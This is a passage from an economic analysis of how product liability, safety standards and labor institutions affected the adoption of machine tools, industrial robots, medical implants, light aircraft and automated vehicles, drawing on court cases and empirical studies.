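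The industry's later history also suggests that liability costs played a small part in its decline. American builders' share of their home market held at about 50% from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, then fell to about 40% by 1999 and 35% by 2006, according to testimony at the two hearings. Liability premiums fell from 1987 to at least 1998. In 1999 the industry's chairman reported that Asian builders had cut prices on some standard machines by 30% to 50% in a single year. Those cuts were many times what a median builder spent on liability.

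Liability could still have slowed the technology by using up research money. SMS Group's suits cost almost four times as much as the $1.7 million federal grant that helped it develop a system to keep its machines accurate as they heated up. A small builder that could not easily borrow may have had to give up such projects. But factories could buy foreign machines instead, so a loss for an American builder did not necessarily delay automation in American factories. Imports rose from 25% to 50% of American machine purchases between 1981 and 1986, a period that included the insurance shortage.

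### The Robert Williams case and later robot suits

On January 25, 1979, a machine that moved castings in and out of a storage rack killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. Williams had climbed into the rack to fetch parts by hand when an arm of the machine struck him on the head. Workers' compensation law barred his family from suing Ford, so they sued the builder, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the system lacked adequate safeguards, such as an alarm to warn workers that the arm was near.

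In August 1983 a jury awarded the family $10 million. The award was later raised, and Litton then settled for an undisclosed amount. Newspapers reported the death as the first caused by a robot, although the machine was an automated storage system, not the kind of robot arm that car makers were buying to weld and paint.

Robot makers won some later suits. In *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation* (1997), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a worker killed in a robot's enclosed work area because the evidence did not show that a defect had caused the death. In *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), a New York appeals court dismissed claims against companies that had supplied parts of a robotic loading system to General Motors. The parts themselves were not defective, and General Motors had assembled the system.

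The *Jones* case shows why robot makers had more protection than builders of complete presses. A robot arm needs a tool, a program and a place to work, and these are often chosen by a specialist company called an integrator or by the factory itself. So an injured worker may have trouble proving that the arm was at fault.

The Williams verdict had no clear effect on robot sales. American robot makers sold less later in the 1980s, mainly because car makers cut their orders and buyers turned to imports. Foreign makers faced the same American courts, so if the verdict had frightened buyers or sellers, it should have held back imports too.

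The possible effect on prices was also small. If the robot industry had expected to pay one $10 million verdict every year, this would have added 4.4% to the price of the $225.5 million worth of robots it shipped in 1984. The robot was less than half the cost of a typical installation, so the installation would have cost about 2% more. That increase would have delayed a purchase by two months if installation costs were falling by 10% a year, or by nearly seven months if they were falling by 3.4%. Verdicts of that size against robot makers were rare.

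### Fences, lockouts and safety standards

Safety rules had a more visible effect on how factories used robots. In July 1984 a worker at a Michigan die-casting plant entered a robot's work area while it was running. The robot pinned him against a steel post, and he later died. Federal safety researchers responded with an alert recommending fences with gates that cut the robot's power when opened.

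The robot industry's trade association published the first American robot safety standard, R15.06, in 1986. It was voluntary, but safety inspectors and courts could use it as evidence of what a careful company would do. It was meant to keep people out of a robot's reach while the robot ran automatically, using fences, gates or sensors. When a technician had to stand near the robot to program it, the standard limited the arm's speed to 10 inches per second. In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a general rule on lockouts, which requires workers who service a machine to shut off its power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart it.

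Insurers could reinforce such practices by charging careful companies less. Connolly describes a premium as a message to the buyer, which works only if the buyer can reduce its losses. A robot maker could add a safety switch to its next model, but a machine-tool builder could do very little about a press it had sold 40 years earlier. A higher premium on that risk punished the builder without making the press safer.

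Fences made robots more expensive to install but did not prevent their use. If a fence and gate added $5,000 to a $125,000 installation, they would have delayed a buyer by about four and a half months if costs were falling by 10% a year, or just over a year if costs were falling by 3.4%. Lockouts also reduced production time whenever a robot jammed and someone had to go inside the fence.

The fencing rule, though, nearly excluded robots from work they would have to do side by side with people, however cheap the robots became. It probably caused little delay in the 1980s, because robots could not yet detect a person or limit the force of a collision, and few employers would have put them next to workers even without a standard. The rule mattered more once robots had the necessary sensors, and the standards then changed to allow shared work under certain conditions.

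The International Organization for Standardization published its own robot standard, ISO 10218, in 1992, and the American standard later adopted its text. The 2025 revision includes guidance, first published separately in 2016, on robots that share space with people. It also makes the requirements for safety controls more explicit and addresses cyberattacks that could make a robot dangerous. It covers the whole application as well as the arm, since even a slow, light robot can injure someone if it is holding a knife.

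### Safer machines and dangerous jobs

A delay in adopting a machine can be worthwhile if it comes from making the machine safer. Suppose a guard adds $3,000 to the price of a press and cuts the chance that the press will cause a $1 million injury from one in 200 to one in 1,000. The expected cost of injuries falls from $5,000 to $1,000, so the guard saves $4,000 for $3,000. If the higher price leads a factory to buy the press a few weeks later, the factory loses a little production time, but society gains more than the guard cost. A count of years to adoption includes the delay but not the reduction in injuries. Unlike the guard, the $5.1 million that builders spent on lawyers for every 100 claims did not make any machine safer.

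Injury costs could also speed up automation. American employers pay workers' compensation premiums as a percentage of wages, at higher rates for dangerous work. If the rate for press operators is 10%, an employer that replaces two operators earning $30,000 each saves $6,000 a year in premiums in addition to $60,000 in wages. If machine costs fall by 10% a year, the extra saving brings the purchase forward by about 11 months, compared with the three-week delay from the median builder's liability costs. The saving is smaller if the new machine still needs an operator or creates new dangers for the people who repair it. But early robots went mainly into jobs where this incentive was strong, such as lifting hot castings, spraying paint and welding.

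## What later statistics show about liability and innovation

Machine-tool builders could document what lawsuits cost them, but not whether those costs kept better machines off the market. Economists have since tested whether liability slows innovation, using data on research spending, patents and sales, mostly from other industries. Liability slowed some new products and encouraged others, depending on who paid for injuries and what the new product replaced.

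### Riskier and safer machines

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, model a firm deciding how hard to work on a new technology. Each technology earns an expected profit b before liability and injures someone with probability r. The firm's expected cost per injury is H, which includes the staff time and lost reputation that insurance does not cover. Expected profit after liability is therefore b − rH.

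The firm chooses x, the probability that it succeeds in developing the new technology, and spends x²/2 on research. If it fails, it keeps selling the old one. With N for the new technology and O for the old, it maximizes

x(b_N − r_N H) + (1 − x)(b_O − r_O H) − x²/2

Raising x a little gains the difference between the two profits and costs x, so the best choice is

x = b_N − b_O + (r_O − r_N)H

Suppose a firm sells a hand-fed press with b = 0.4 and r = 0.2, in arbitrary units. It could develop a faster press that is more dangerous (b = 0.7, r = 0.4) or a press that a robot loads, which is safer but only slightly more profitable (b = 0.5, r = 0.1). Its effort on each depends on H:

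| New machine | No liability (H = 0) | H = 1 | H = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, riskier press | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Robot-loaded, safer press | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If the firm repeated the same effort every year until it succeeded, liability of H = 1 would lengthen the average wait for the faster press from about three years to ten and shorten the average wait for the robot-loaded press from ten years to five.

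Liability encourages the firm to work on the safer press because it can then avoid liability for the old one. A start-up that has never sold a press has no such liability to avoid. Its effort is b_N − r_N H, so liability of H = 1 reduces its work on the robot-loaded press from 0.5 to 0.4. The start-up gains only if liability makes its competitors' presses more expensive and lets it charge more for its own.

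### Research spending and liability costs

Viscusi and Moore tested the relationship between liability and innovation in 1993 with data on large American manufacturers from 1980 to 1984. According to Galasso and Luo, the study found that companies with higher expected liability insurance costs spent more of their revenue on research, but that the relationship reversed when those costs were very high. The link was mainly with research on products rather than production processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

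Geistfeld reports that ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s. He also notes Viscusi and Moore's finding that companies with new products paid more for liability insurance. Research could therefore have raised insurance costs rather than the reverse, and comparing companies at a single point in time cannot fully separate the two effects.

In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives at the largest American public companies, over half said liability had led their companies to add safety features, and about 20% said it had led them to decide against introducing new products. Geistfeld considers the survey the most reliable of its kind.

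### Caps on malpractice awards

A cap on malpractice awards reduces the liability of doctors, who use medical devices but usually do not make them. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016) compared patents across American states from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed caps on awards for pain and suffering. When a state had a cap, its inventors applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents, after adjustment for the state's usual level and the national trend, or four fewer a year in a typical state. Galasso and Luo's later summary gives the decline as 15%.

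Medical device patents probably declined in states with damage caps because doctors had less need for devices that protect them from lawsuits, such as monitors that catch a problem early. The decline was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. Patents for nonmedical measuring instruments did not change, so the states with caps were probably not becoming less inventive in general. The number of the most frequently cited patents did not decline either, which suggests that the caps prevented few major inventions.

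A factory employer is in a position like the doctor's, because the workers' compensation bar limits what the employer owes an injured worker, much as a permanent cap on damages would. If employers respond as doctors did, the bar has reduced their demand for safer machines, including automated ones that keep workers' hands away from the cutter. Insurance premiums that rise with injury rates offset part of this effect.

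### How implant makers lost their suppliers

In the late 1980s surgeons noticed that a widely used jaw implant was breaking apart in patients. Its maker, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

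Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, studied the consequences for other implants. DuPont and Dow Chemical stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, and about 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from other suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials mattered more than patients' fear of implants. The polymer makers' own patenting did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

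In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had not designed or made. Implant patents recovered gradually, four to five years later, after staying low for about twelve years. They did not then rise above their expected level, so companies probably lost some inventions for good.

Suppliers might have been able to cover the cost of liability if they could have charged for it in advance. If DuPont's revenue was $3,000, it supplied enough polymer for 60,000 implants, and its $40 million in legal costs came to about $670 per implant. Many patients would have paid that much more for an implant that worked. But suppliers could not predict the figure, and they had trouble charging implant makers a special price because large wholesalers often distributed the polymers. Liability normally raises costs, but here it worked more like a blocking rule, because implant makers often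 could not buy the material at any price.

### New products during lawsuits

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass lawsuits over one type of device, its chance of applying to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new device of that type fell by about 40%. Applications from competitors selling the same type also fell, but by less. Applications for other types of device did not fall.

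The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and new applications recovered soon after they ended. A company that introduced products at 60% of its normal rate for seven years would fall behind by almost three years' worth of products. Companies hold back partly because a plaintiff's lawyers may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. The devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

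The companies' patenting did not slow during the lawsuits. A study that counted only patents would therefore have missed the delay.

Companies also improve safety without losing in court. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in brain scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers because the hospital had set up the machine incorrectly. Even so, patent applications for radiation safety more than doubled relative to other scanner technology, according to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*. Publicity had made hospitals and doctors want safer scanners.

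### Light aircraft and the 1994 law

Small aircraft are a closer match for machine tools than medical devices are, because they stay in use for decades and their makers could once be sued over planes of any age. In 1994 the General Aviation Revitalization Act barred suits against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once 18 years had passed since delivery. Machine-tool builders never obtained a national time limit of this kind.

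American manufacturers' shipments of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The industry's spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. By the end of 1986, Cessna and Beech had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston planes. Cessna, Beech and Piper said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built. That was most of the average price of a new single-engine plane, which was almost $112,000 in 1990.

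*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) attributes a 90% drop in plane sales to liability costs. The experts GAO consulted agreed that liability played a large role, but they also blamed recessions, expensive fuel, the end of a tax credit and the many cheap used planes left over from the 1970s.

The liability cost per aircraft was also high partly because sales had fallen. The industry shipped about 2,500 aircraft in 1985, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), and $210 million spread over that number is $84,000 each. Spread over the 18,000 aircraft of 1978, it would have been less than $12,000. A recession that cut sales could therefore have raised the liability cost of each new plane and driven away more buyers. Some pilots built their own planes instead, and from 1989 to 1992 new registrations of kit planes outnumbered those of factory-built single-engine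 planes.

After the law passed, lawsuits became much less common. One large manufacturer had about 900 open cases in the early 1980s and about 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech resumed production, and the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that, according to the manufacturers' association, research and development spending had risen 150% in five years.

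However, shipments in 2000 were still only 16% of the 1978 figure, and the average price of a piston aircraft rose 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999. A strong economy and a new market in shared business aircraft also helped the recovery. The law left makers liable for newer planes, so the rebound does not measure the whole effect of liability. At most, liability kept new single-engine planes from Cessna and Beech largely off the market for about eight years before the law, and weak demand caused some of that gap.

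### Accidents after the 1994 law

The law also allowed economists to test whether lawsuits made flying safer. After 1994, owners lost the right to sue a plane's manufacturer when the plane turned 18, even though its design did not change at that age. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used records for 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and found that the yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% once the owner could no longer sue. They found no such drop when they tested 1987 as the year the law passed. The final version of the paper puts the decline at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

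Owners seem to have become more careful. They retired more of their old planes and flew much less at night. Nelson and Drews found that liability had also made flying more dangerous because fewer people bought new planes. The fleet aged as a result, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000.

This evidence supports one of the machine-tool builders' arguments, that suits over old machines can leave the people who control those machines with less reason to be careful. But an employer who removes a guard risks a worker's hand, not his own life as a pilot does when he skips an inspection. Ending suits over old presses would have given employers only a much weaker incentive to be careful, by stopping them from recovering the benefits they had paid. The effect of an aging fleet applies more directly to factories, because a factory that postpones buying a new press keeps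 its workers at the old one.

### What applies to factory machines and vehicles

Aircraft and machine tools differ mainly in how much liability cost their makers. Liability made up most of the price of a small plane in 1987 but only 0.6% of the median machine-tool builder's sales in the mid-2000s. A national time limit would therefore have done much less for machine-tool sales than the 1994 law did for aircraft.

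The medical studies measure patents and new products, not how widely a technology is used. A delayed product is also easier to replace in a factory than in medicine, where a substitute may need federal approval. The 36% and 40% declines are therefore a poor basis for estimating how long lawsuits delayed factory automation.

Losing suppliers is a more serious risk for robots and vehicles, because it can affect every maker at once. Both depend on chips, sensors and software from companies that sell mostly to other industries. According to Brookings, a Medtronic executive said that some established chip makers had refused to supply chips for implants. The legal rule that protected parts makers in the *Jones* robot case also protected DuPont, but the company still went through ten years of litigation. Suppliers are most likely to withdraw when they earn little from the product, cannot predict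 the injuries, and sell to small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. A large car maker can promise to cover a supplier's losses, but a robotics start-up usually cannot.

Automated vehicles also change who pays for injuries. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary cars injure 20 people a year, and that the car maker pays for one of them while drivers and their insurers pay for the rest. If automated cars cut the injuries to ten but their maker pays for all ten, the maker's liability is ten times as high. Galasso and Luo expect this shift in liability toward manufacturers, but their formula uses the same H for the old and new technology, so it would wrongly predict that liability encourages the maker to develop the safer car.

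Whether liability encourages automation depends partly on who owns the cars. A taxi company that develops its own driving system already pays for its drivers' crashes, so liability would encourage it to automate, because it would then pay for ten injuries instead of nearly all 20. A manufacturer that sells cars to the public gets the same benefit only if buyers pay more for the car because they need less insurance.

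## Unions and robots across countries since the 1990s

American plant surveys from the 1980s showed no clear effect of unions on the use of machine tools, but every plant in them operated under the same national labor law. Union strength varies much more between countries. In 2013 American factories had fewer robots per worker than factories in most other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022). If strong unions slowed automation, American factories should have had more robots per worker than European ones, because American unions are weaker.

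Collective agreements covered almost all workers in France, Italy and Spain, but fewer than 20% of American workers. In the car industry, France had almost 100 robots per 1,000 employees, Italy had 70 and the United States had 40, according to an earlier version of the paper, Presidente (2019). Elsewhere, both versions put the gap between Italy and the United States at only ten robots, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gaps. Robot prices probably do not explain the differences, because they varied little among the six large economies with price data. Unions cannot explain all of them either, because Japanese car makers had about as many robots per employee as French ones, though collective agreements covered fewer than 20% of Japanese workers.

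### The hold-up model

Presidente argues that strong labor rights push firms toward robots because of the hold-up problem. A car maker, for example, buys presses and dies that stamp one model's body panels and have little value to anyone else. It then hires workers and bargains over pay. If the workers refuse to work, the firm loses most of what it spent, so it will pay them more to keep the plant running.

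In the model, a firm first acquires an amount of capital k, at a cost of r per unit, and then hires one worker. If they fail to agree on a wage, the firm loses a fraction σ of its capital cost. This is the sunk part, which the firm cannot recover by selling or reusing the equipment. The worker's bargaining power, β, lies between 0 and 1, and the worker's income elsewhere is zero. The wage is

w = β[p·f(k) − r·k·(1 − σ)]

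where p·f(k) is the value of what the worker produces. The firm can recover only the part 1 − σ of its capital cost by walking away, so the bargain deducts only that part before the two sides divide the rest.

Suppose a worker produces $150,000 a year with capital that costs $50,000 a year, and β is 0.5. If the firm could recover the whole capital cost, the wage would be half of the remaining $100,000, or $50,000. If it could recover nothing, the wage would be half of $150,000, or $75,000. With β at 0.3, the wages would be $30,000 and $45,000. Sunk costs therefore add $25,000 to the wage when workers have more bargaining power and $15,000 when they have less.

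The firm can instead make its product entirely with robots, which do not bargain. Some products are harder to automate than others, and robots are the cheaper choice for a share i* of them:

i* = 1 − f′(k)(1 − β) / (1 − β(1 − σ))

Here f′(k) is the extra output from one more unit of ordinary capital. If f′(k) is 0.8 and no capital cost is sunk, robots make 20% of products whatever the workers' bargaining power, β, because workers can bargain only for a share of what remains after capital costs, and competition between firms leaves nothing to share. If all of the capital cost is sunk, robots make 44% of products when β is 0.3 and 60% when it is 0.5. These figures hold f′(k) fixed. In the full model, f′(k) rises as firms cut back on ordinary capital, which offsets part of the increase in the robots' share.

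The model therefore predicts that strong labor rights will increase robot use most in industries with large sunk costs. It also predicts that the same rights will discourage investment in machines that need workers to run them, because workers can claim part of the return.

In this account, robots avoid hold-up because a firm can reprogram, resell or rent them. But most of the cost of the 1980s welding line described earlier was for other items, many of them specific to one product and hard to resell. A robot line gives workers less leverage mainly because fewer of them remain, though those who do include technicians who may be hard to replace. Presidente expects such skilled workers to have fewer conflicts with management.

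### Robots and labor rights in 35 countries

Presidente tested the model with data on robot shipments to 18 industries in 35 OECD countries from 1993 to 2015. He measured sunk costs by the share of equipment that each American industry bought secondhand in 1994. He took a lower share to mean higher sunk costs, reasoning that firms rarely buy used machines that suit only one purpose. Motor vehicles and chemicals had the highest sunk costs, and construction had the lowest. He left the United States out of the estimates so that American robot purchases could not influence both the sunk-cost measure and the outcome.

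He used four measures of labor's strength, each on a scale from 0 to 1: constitutional rights to organize, bargain and strike; an index of employee representation; the share of workers in unions; and the share covered by collective agreements. The estimates remove average differences between countries and between industries in each year. They show whether countries with stronger labor rights bought disproportionately many robots in industries with high sunk costs.

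Three of the four measures of labor's strength were associated with more robot purchases in industries with high sunk costs. In an industry one standard deviation above the average in sunk costs, moving from 0 to 1 on the representation index was associated with 0.40 more robots a year per 1,000 workers. The figures were 0.23 for constitutional rights and 0.27 for bargaining coverage, both only weakly significant. Union membership had no significant effect. Countries typically differ by only about 0.2 on the representation index, which implies 0.08 more robots a year per 1,000 workers, compared with average purchases of 0.47.

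The prediction about other machines also held on two measures. In industries with high sunk costs, total investment per worker was about a quarter lower in countries with constitutional labor rights. Presidente also found that, as computer chips became cheaper, robot purchases rose more in countries and industries that had more strikes in the early 1990s. He found this pattern with three of his four strike measures, but not with days lost per striking worker.

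Presidente compared how fast robots spread in up to 53 countries from 1995 to 2013 and reports that labor institutions explain up to 34% of the variation. However, that figure is a share of the variation his model explains, which is about 60% of the total. Institutions would then account for at most about a fifth of the total variation.

The estimates also imply that a rise of 25 percentage points in union membership, roughly the gap between the United States and Italy, would add 0.3 robots per 1,000 workers over 18 years. That is more than twelve years of growth at the OECD average of about 0.024 a year. An increase this large probably reflects other differences between countries as well as unions. Presidente cautions that his results do not necessarily show cause and effect, because industry-level data hide differences between firms and cannot rule out other explanations.

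### Workplaces with employee representation

Workplace data can test the link more directly. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a union, a works council (a committee that employees elect to represent them) or a similar body.

About 7% of all workplaces used robots. An earlier version of the study, *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020), put the share at 12% among workplaces with employee representation, which implies about 6% among the rest. Controlling for size, industry, country and other characteristics removed most of that gap. Workplaces with representation were then 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use digital tools to analyze data.

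On the 20-year adoption curve used earlier for machine tools, 1.4 points at this level of adoption equals a head start of about one year. The American survey of the 1980s implied a delay of about one year, but its margin of error was wide enough to include this head start.

The European link between employee representation and robot use does not appear to work through hold-up. It remained after Belloc and colleagues accounted for strikes and for employees' influence over dismissals. It also held only where industry-wide or national agreements set most wages, which leaves a local works council little power to raise them. But the link faded once they accounted for employees' influence on training, work organization and working time. They suggest that representation makes robots easier to introduce because workers help to redesign jobs and learn new ones.

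The 2020 version also tried to isolate the causal effect of representation by using the fact that workplaces under a higher-level wage agreement are more likely to have it. The estimated effect on robots was then about 14 points, ten times as large as in the simple comparison. But those agreements also set wages, and higher wages could lead a firm to buy robots with or without a works council, so the larger estimate may include a wage effect.

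Italy provides a better test, because its law lets workers set up a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and below that size. Representation had no statistically significant effect on robot purchases, but it raised purchases of advanced digital tools by six percentage points. It was also associated with more training and more changes to production methods. The economists tried to account for other employment rules that change at about the same size. Few firms with 15 employees have enough work for a robot, so the result is little evidence about large factories.

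In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) compared German plants with and without a works council and concluded that works councils do not hinder robot adoption. The two groups used and introduced robots equally often, according to Böckler Impuls (2025), a newsletter from a German foundation linked to the unions.

German law helps to explain this, because it protects workers' jobs without letting them forbid a robot. A works council can object to a dismissal, and only a labor court can override the objection, but on new technology the employer mainly has to consult the council. According to Belloc and colleagues, however, Genz and colleagues found in 2019 that works councils reduced the use of digital technology in German plants, except where many employees did physically demanding work.

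### Why unions can discourage research but not robots

Older research reached a more negative conclusion about unions and new technology. In 2003, Menezes-Filho and Van Reenen reviewed 31 studies, and in 2013, Doucouliagos and Laroche combined the results of 27. Berton, Dughera and Ricci summarize both in *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (2018).

Most of the American and Canadian studies in the first review found that unions reduced innovation. European studies mostly found small or statistically insignificant effects, and some suggested that unions helped when their bargaining power was low and hurt when it was high. Doucouliagos and Laroche covered the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany and found a negative effect in all four, though it had weakened over time. But Berton and colleagues found that unionized firms in Italy were more likely to file patents before the 2008 financial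 crisis.

These findings do not contradict the evidence on robots, because 19 of the 31 studies in the 2003 review measured research spending or its results. Only 12 concerned the adoption or spread of technology. A firm cannot recover money it has spent on research, and it usually needs workers to turn the result into a product. A strong union can therefore claim part of the return, which makes the research less attractive. A robot, by contrast, reduces the number of workers the firm has to share the return with.

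The level at which unions bargain may explain the difference between North America and Europe. American unions usually bargain with one company or plant, so a firm that becomes more profitable through research can expect its union to ask for more. Under an industry-wide agreement, the firm pays the same basic wage as its competitors and keeps more of the gain. This fits with Belloc and colleagues, who found the link between representation and robots only in places with centralized wage-setting.

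Lower research spending could still slow automation by delaying better machines. The delay is probably small for factories in any one country, because they can buy foreign machines. But if unions reduced research in every country that makes robots, all buyers would wait for the same machines, and comparing those countries would not show the delay.

### Aging, industry mix and reverse causation

Many countries with strong unions also have older populations than the United States, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms buy robots as middle-aged workers become scarce. Presidente accounted for aging using the expected change in the ratio of people aged 55 and over to those aged 20 to 54. In the 2019 version of the paper, labor institutions explained three times as much of the variation in robot use as aging did. In the 2022 version, which covers more countries,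 they explained slightly less than aging did.

Belloc and colleagues found that the link between representation and robots held only in countries that were aging quickly. They suggest that representation matters most where a shortage of middle-aged workers forces firms to reorganize. Older workforces in plants with representation probably do not explain the link, because in a 2013 survey the share of employees over 50 did not differ much between plants with and without representation.

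A country with a large car industry will also have many robots whatever its unions do, because car makers use almost half of all the robots in OECD countries. Presidente's industry estimates avoid this problem by comparing the same industry in different countries. His 53-country comparison controls for income, population, schooling and the initial number of robots, but not directly for the size of the car industry. The initial number of robots probably captures part of that difference.

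Robots can also affect unions. In IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, Agnolin, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig report that union membership in 15 Western European countries fell more from 2002 to 2018 in regions that were more exposed to robots. This happened mainly because jobs moved out of manufacturing, where unions were strong, rather than because workers in automated factories left their unions. The jobs moved to services such as shops, restaurants and personal care, where workplaces are small and turnover is high.

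This effect would make places with many robots look less unionized, so a simple comparison would understate any tendency of unions to encourage robots. The effect probably does not distort Presidente's 53-country comparison much, because he measured institutions in 1994, before most of the robots were installed. The European workplace comparison uses robot data from a single year, 2019, and could instead overstate that tendency, because a plant that invests in robots may expect to stay open for decades, which gives its employees more reason to organize.

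### Interviews with robot makers and users

For *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), Sanneman, Fourie and Shah interviewed robot makers, manufacturers that use robots and research institutes, mainly in Europe, as part of a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project on the future of work. Worker resistance did not seem to have slowed adoption much, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. The MIT researchers gave two reasons. European laws and contracts limit layoffs, so workers have less to fear from robots. Leading companies had also learned that involving workers in designing a production line led to better technical decisions and made the new machines more acceptable.

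The interviewees complained more about the cost of integration, or fitting a robot into a production line. One large integrator said that "robots are now inexpensive, but integration is not." Firms often had to bring the integrator back for even a small change to a line. Large manufacturers had to connect new robots to equipment that was 15 to 20 years old, while small firms made too few of each product to recover the cost. Camera systems that worked in a laboratory often failed in a factory.

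The MIT researchers interviewed research institutes and companies that make or use robots, so firms that had given up on robots because of a labor dispute were less likely to be included. The Robot Report also describes no interviews with unions. Still, a robot maker that lost many sales to union opposition would have had good reason to mention it.

As in the 1980s, high integration costs make the price of the whole system fall more slowly than the price of the robot. Any rule that raises costs therefore delays automation for longer.

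### Layoffs, retraining and pay

Employee representation had clearer effects on workers after plants installed robots. Findeisen and colleagues followed production workers in German plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They matched each worker with a similar one at a plant that had not adopted robots but was in the same industry and had the same works council status. The sample included 17,721 workers in 718 plants. In adopting plants with a works council, workers were about four percentage points more likely to keep their jobs at the plant than their matched counterparts. There was no such gain for workers in adopting plants without a council.

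Older workers benefited most from works councils. Three years after the robots arrived, workers aged 55 or over were about two percentage points more likely to have a job, at the same firm or elsewhere, because of a council. Younger workers who lost their jobs usually found others. Councils raised wages by about 3.5% among older workers and those in routine manual jobs, mainly by preventing pay cuts. They limited pay gains for employees outside production, according to a summary by Findeisen and colleagues.

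The effect of works councils on job security depended on the labor market. Where workers were hard to replace, plants with and without a council kept similar shares of their employees, probably because managers already had reason to avoid layoffs.

Plants with a works council also trained a larger share of their employees. The gap with other plants was about five percentage points before the robots arrived, grew to nearly 15 around the time they arrived, and then returned to about five. Plants with a council bought better robots but not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterward. Findeisen and colleagues explain this by the cost of protecting workers. If a firm must keep or retrain the people a robot replaces, a robot that saves only a little money is no longer worth buying, so the firm chooses a more productive one.

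Under that explanation, job protection raises costs, which should delay the least profitable projects. Robot adoption rates at the German plants showed no such delay. But the comparison of workers includes only plants that adopted robots, so it cannot show whether a council led another plant to drop a project. Plants with councils also tend to be larger and more productive, and the matching may not remove every difference.

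Protecting current workers seems to hurt the job prospects of people who do not yet work in the industry. *Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) compared 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. As exposure to robots increased, industrial employment of young and less educated people fell more in countries with strong unions. Workers over 35 and those with a university education did better in those countries.

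This pattern resembles the bargains that American printers and dockworkers made, which protected existing workers but not later recruits. Its effect on unemployment was smaller. As robots spread, unemployment among less educated workers stayed about the same in countries with strong unions and fell from a higher level in countries with weak ones.

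## Automated vehicles: crashes, liability and insurance, 2009 to 2026

Injury law should matter more for automated vehicles than for factory machines. A press or a robot mostly endangers the people who work beside it, and their employer owes them only fixed benefits. A driverless car can kill a stranger, whose family can sue for full damages. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and several companies later promised driverless cars by about 2020. Most of those promises failed, and liability is one of several possible reasons.

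### Promises and deployment

When California legalized testing in September 2012, Google cofounder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use the company's self-driving cars within five years. Nissan promised in 2013 to sell affordable ones by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would build a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and GM said in 2017 that it would open a large robotaxi service in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted that there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

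Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, came close to these dates in one place. In October 2020 it opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023. No company sells a car that can drive itself everywhere.

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). By the end of October it operated in 15 American cities and had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Its fleet had at least 3,600 cars, based on Bloomberg's city figures (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

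Automated vehicles still account for very little of the driving in the United States. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles of all companies drove 187 million miles in the country in 2025. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so the share was about 0.006%.

Driverless freight is newer. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which built the truck, asked for one.

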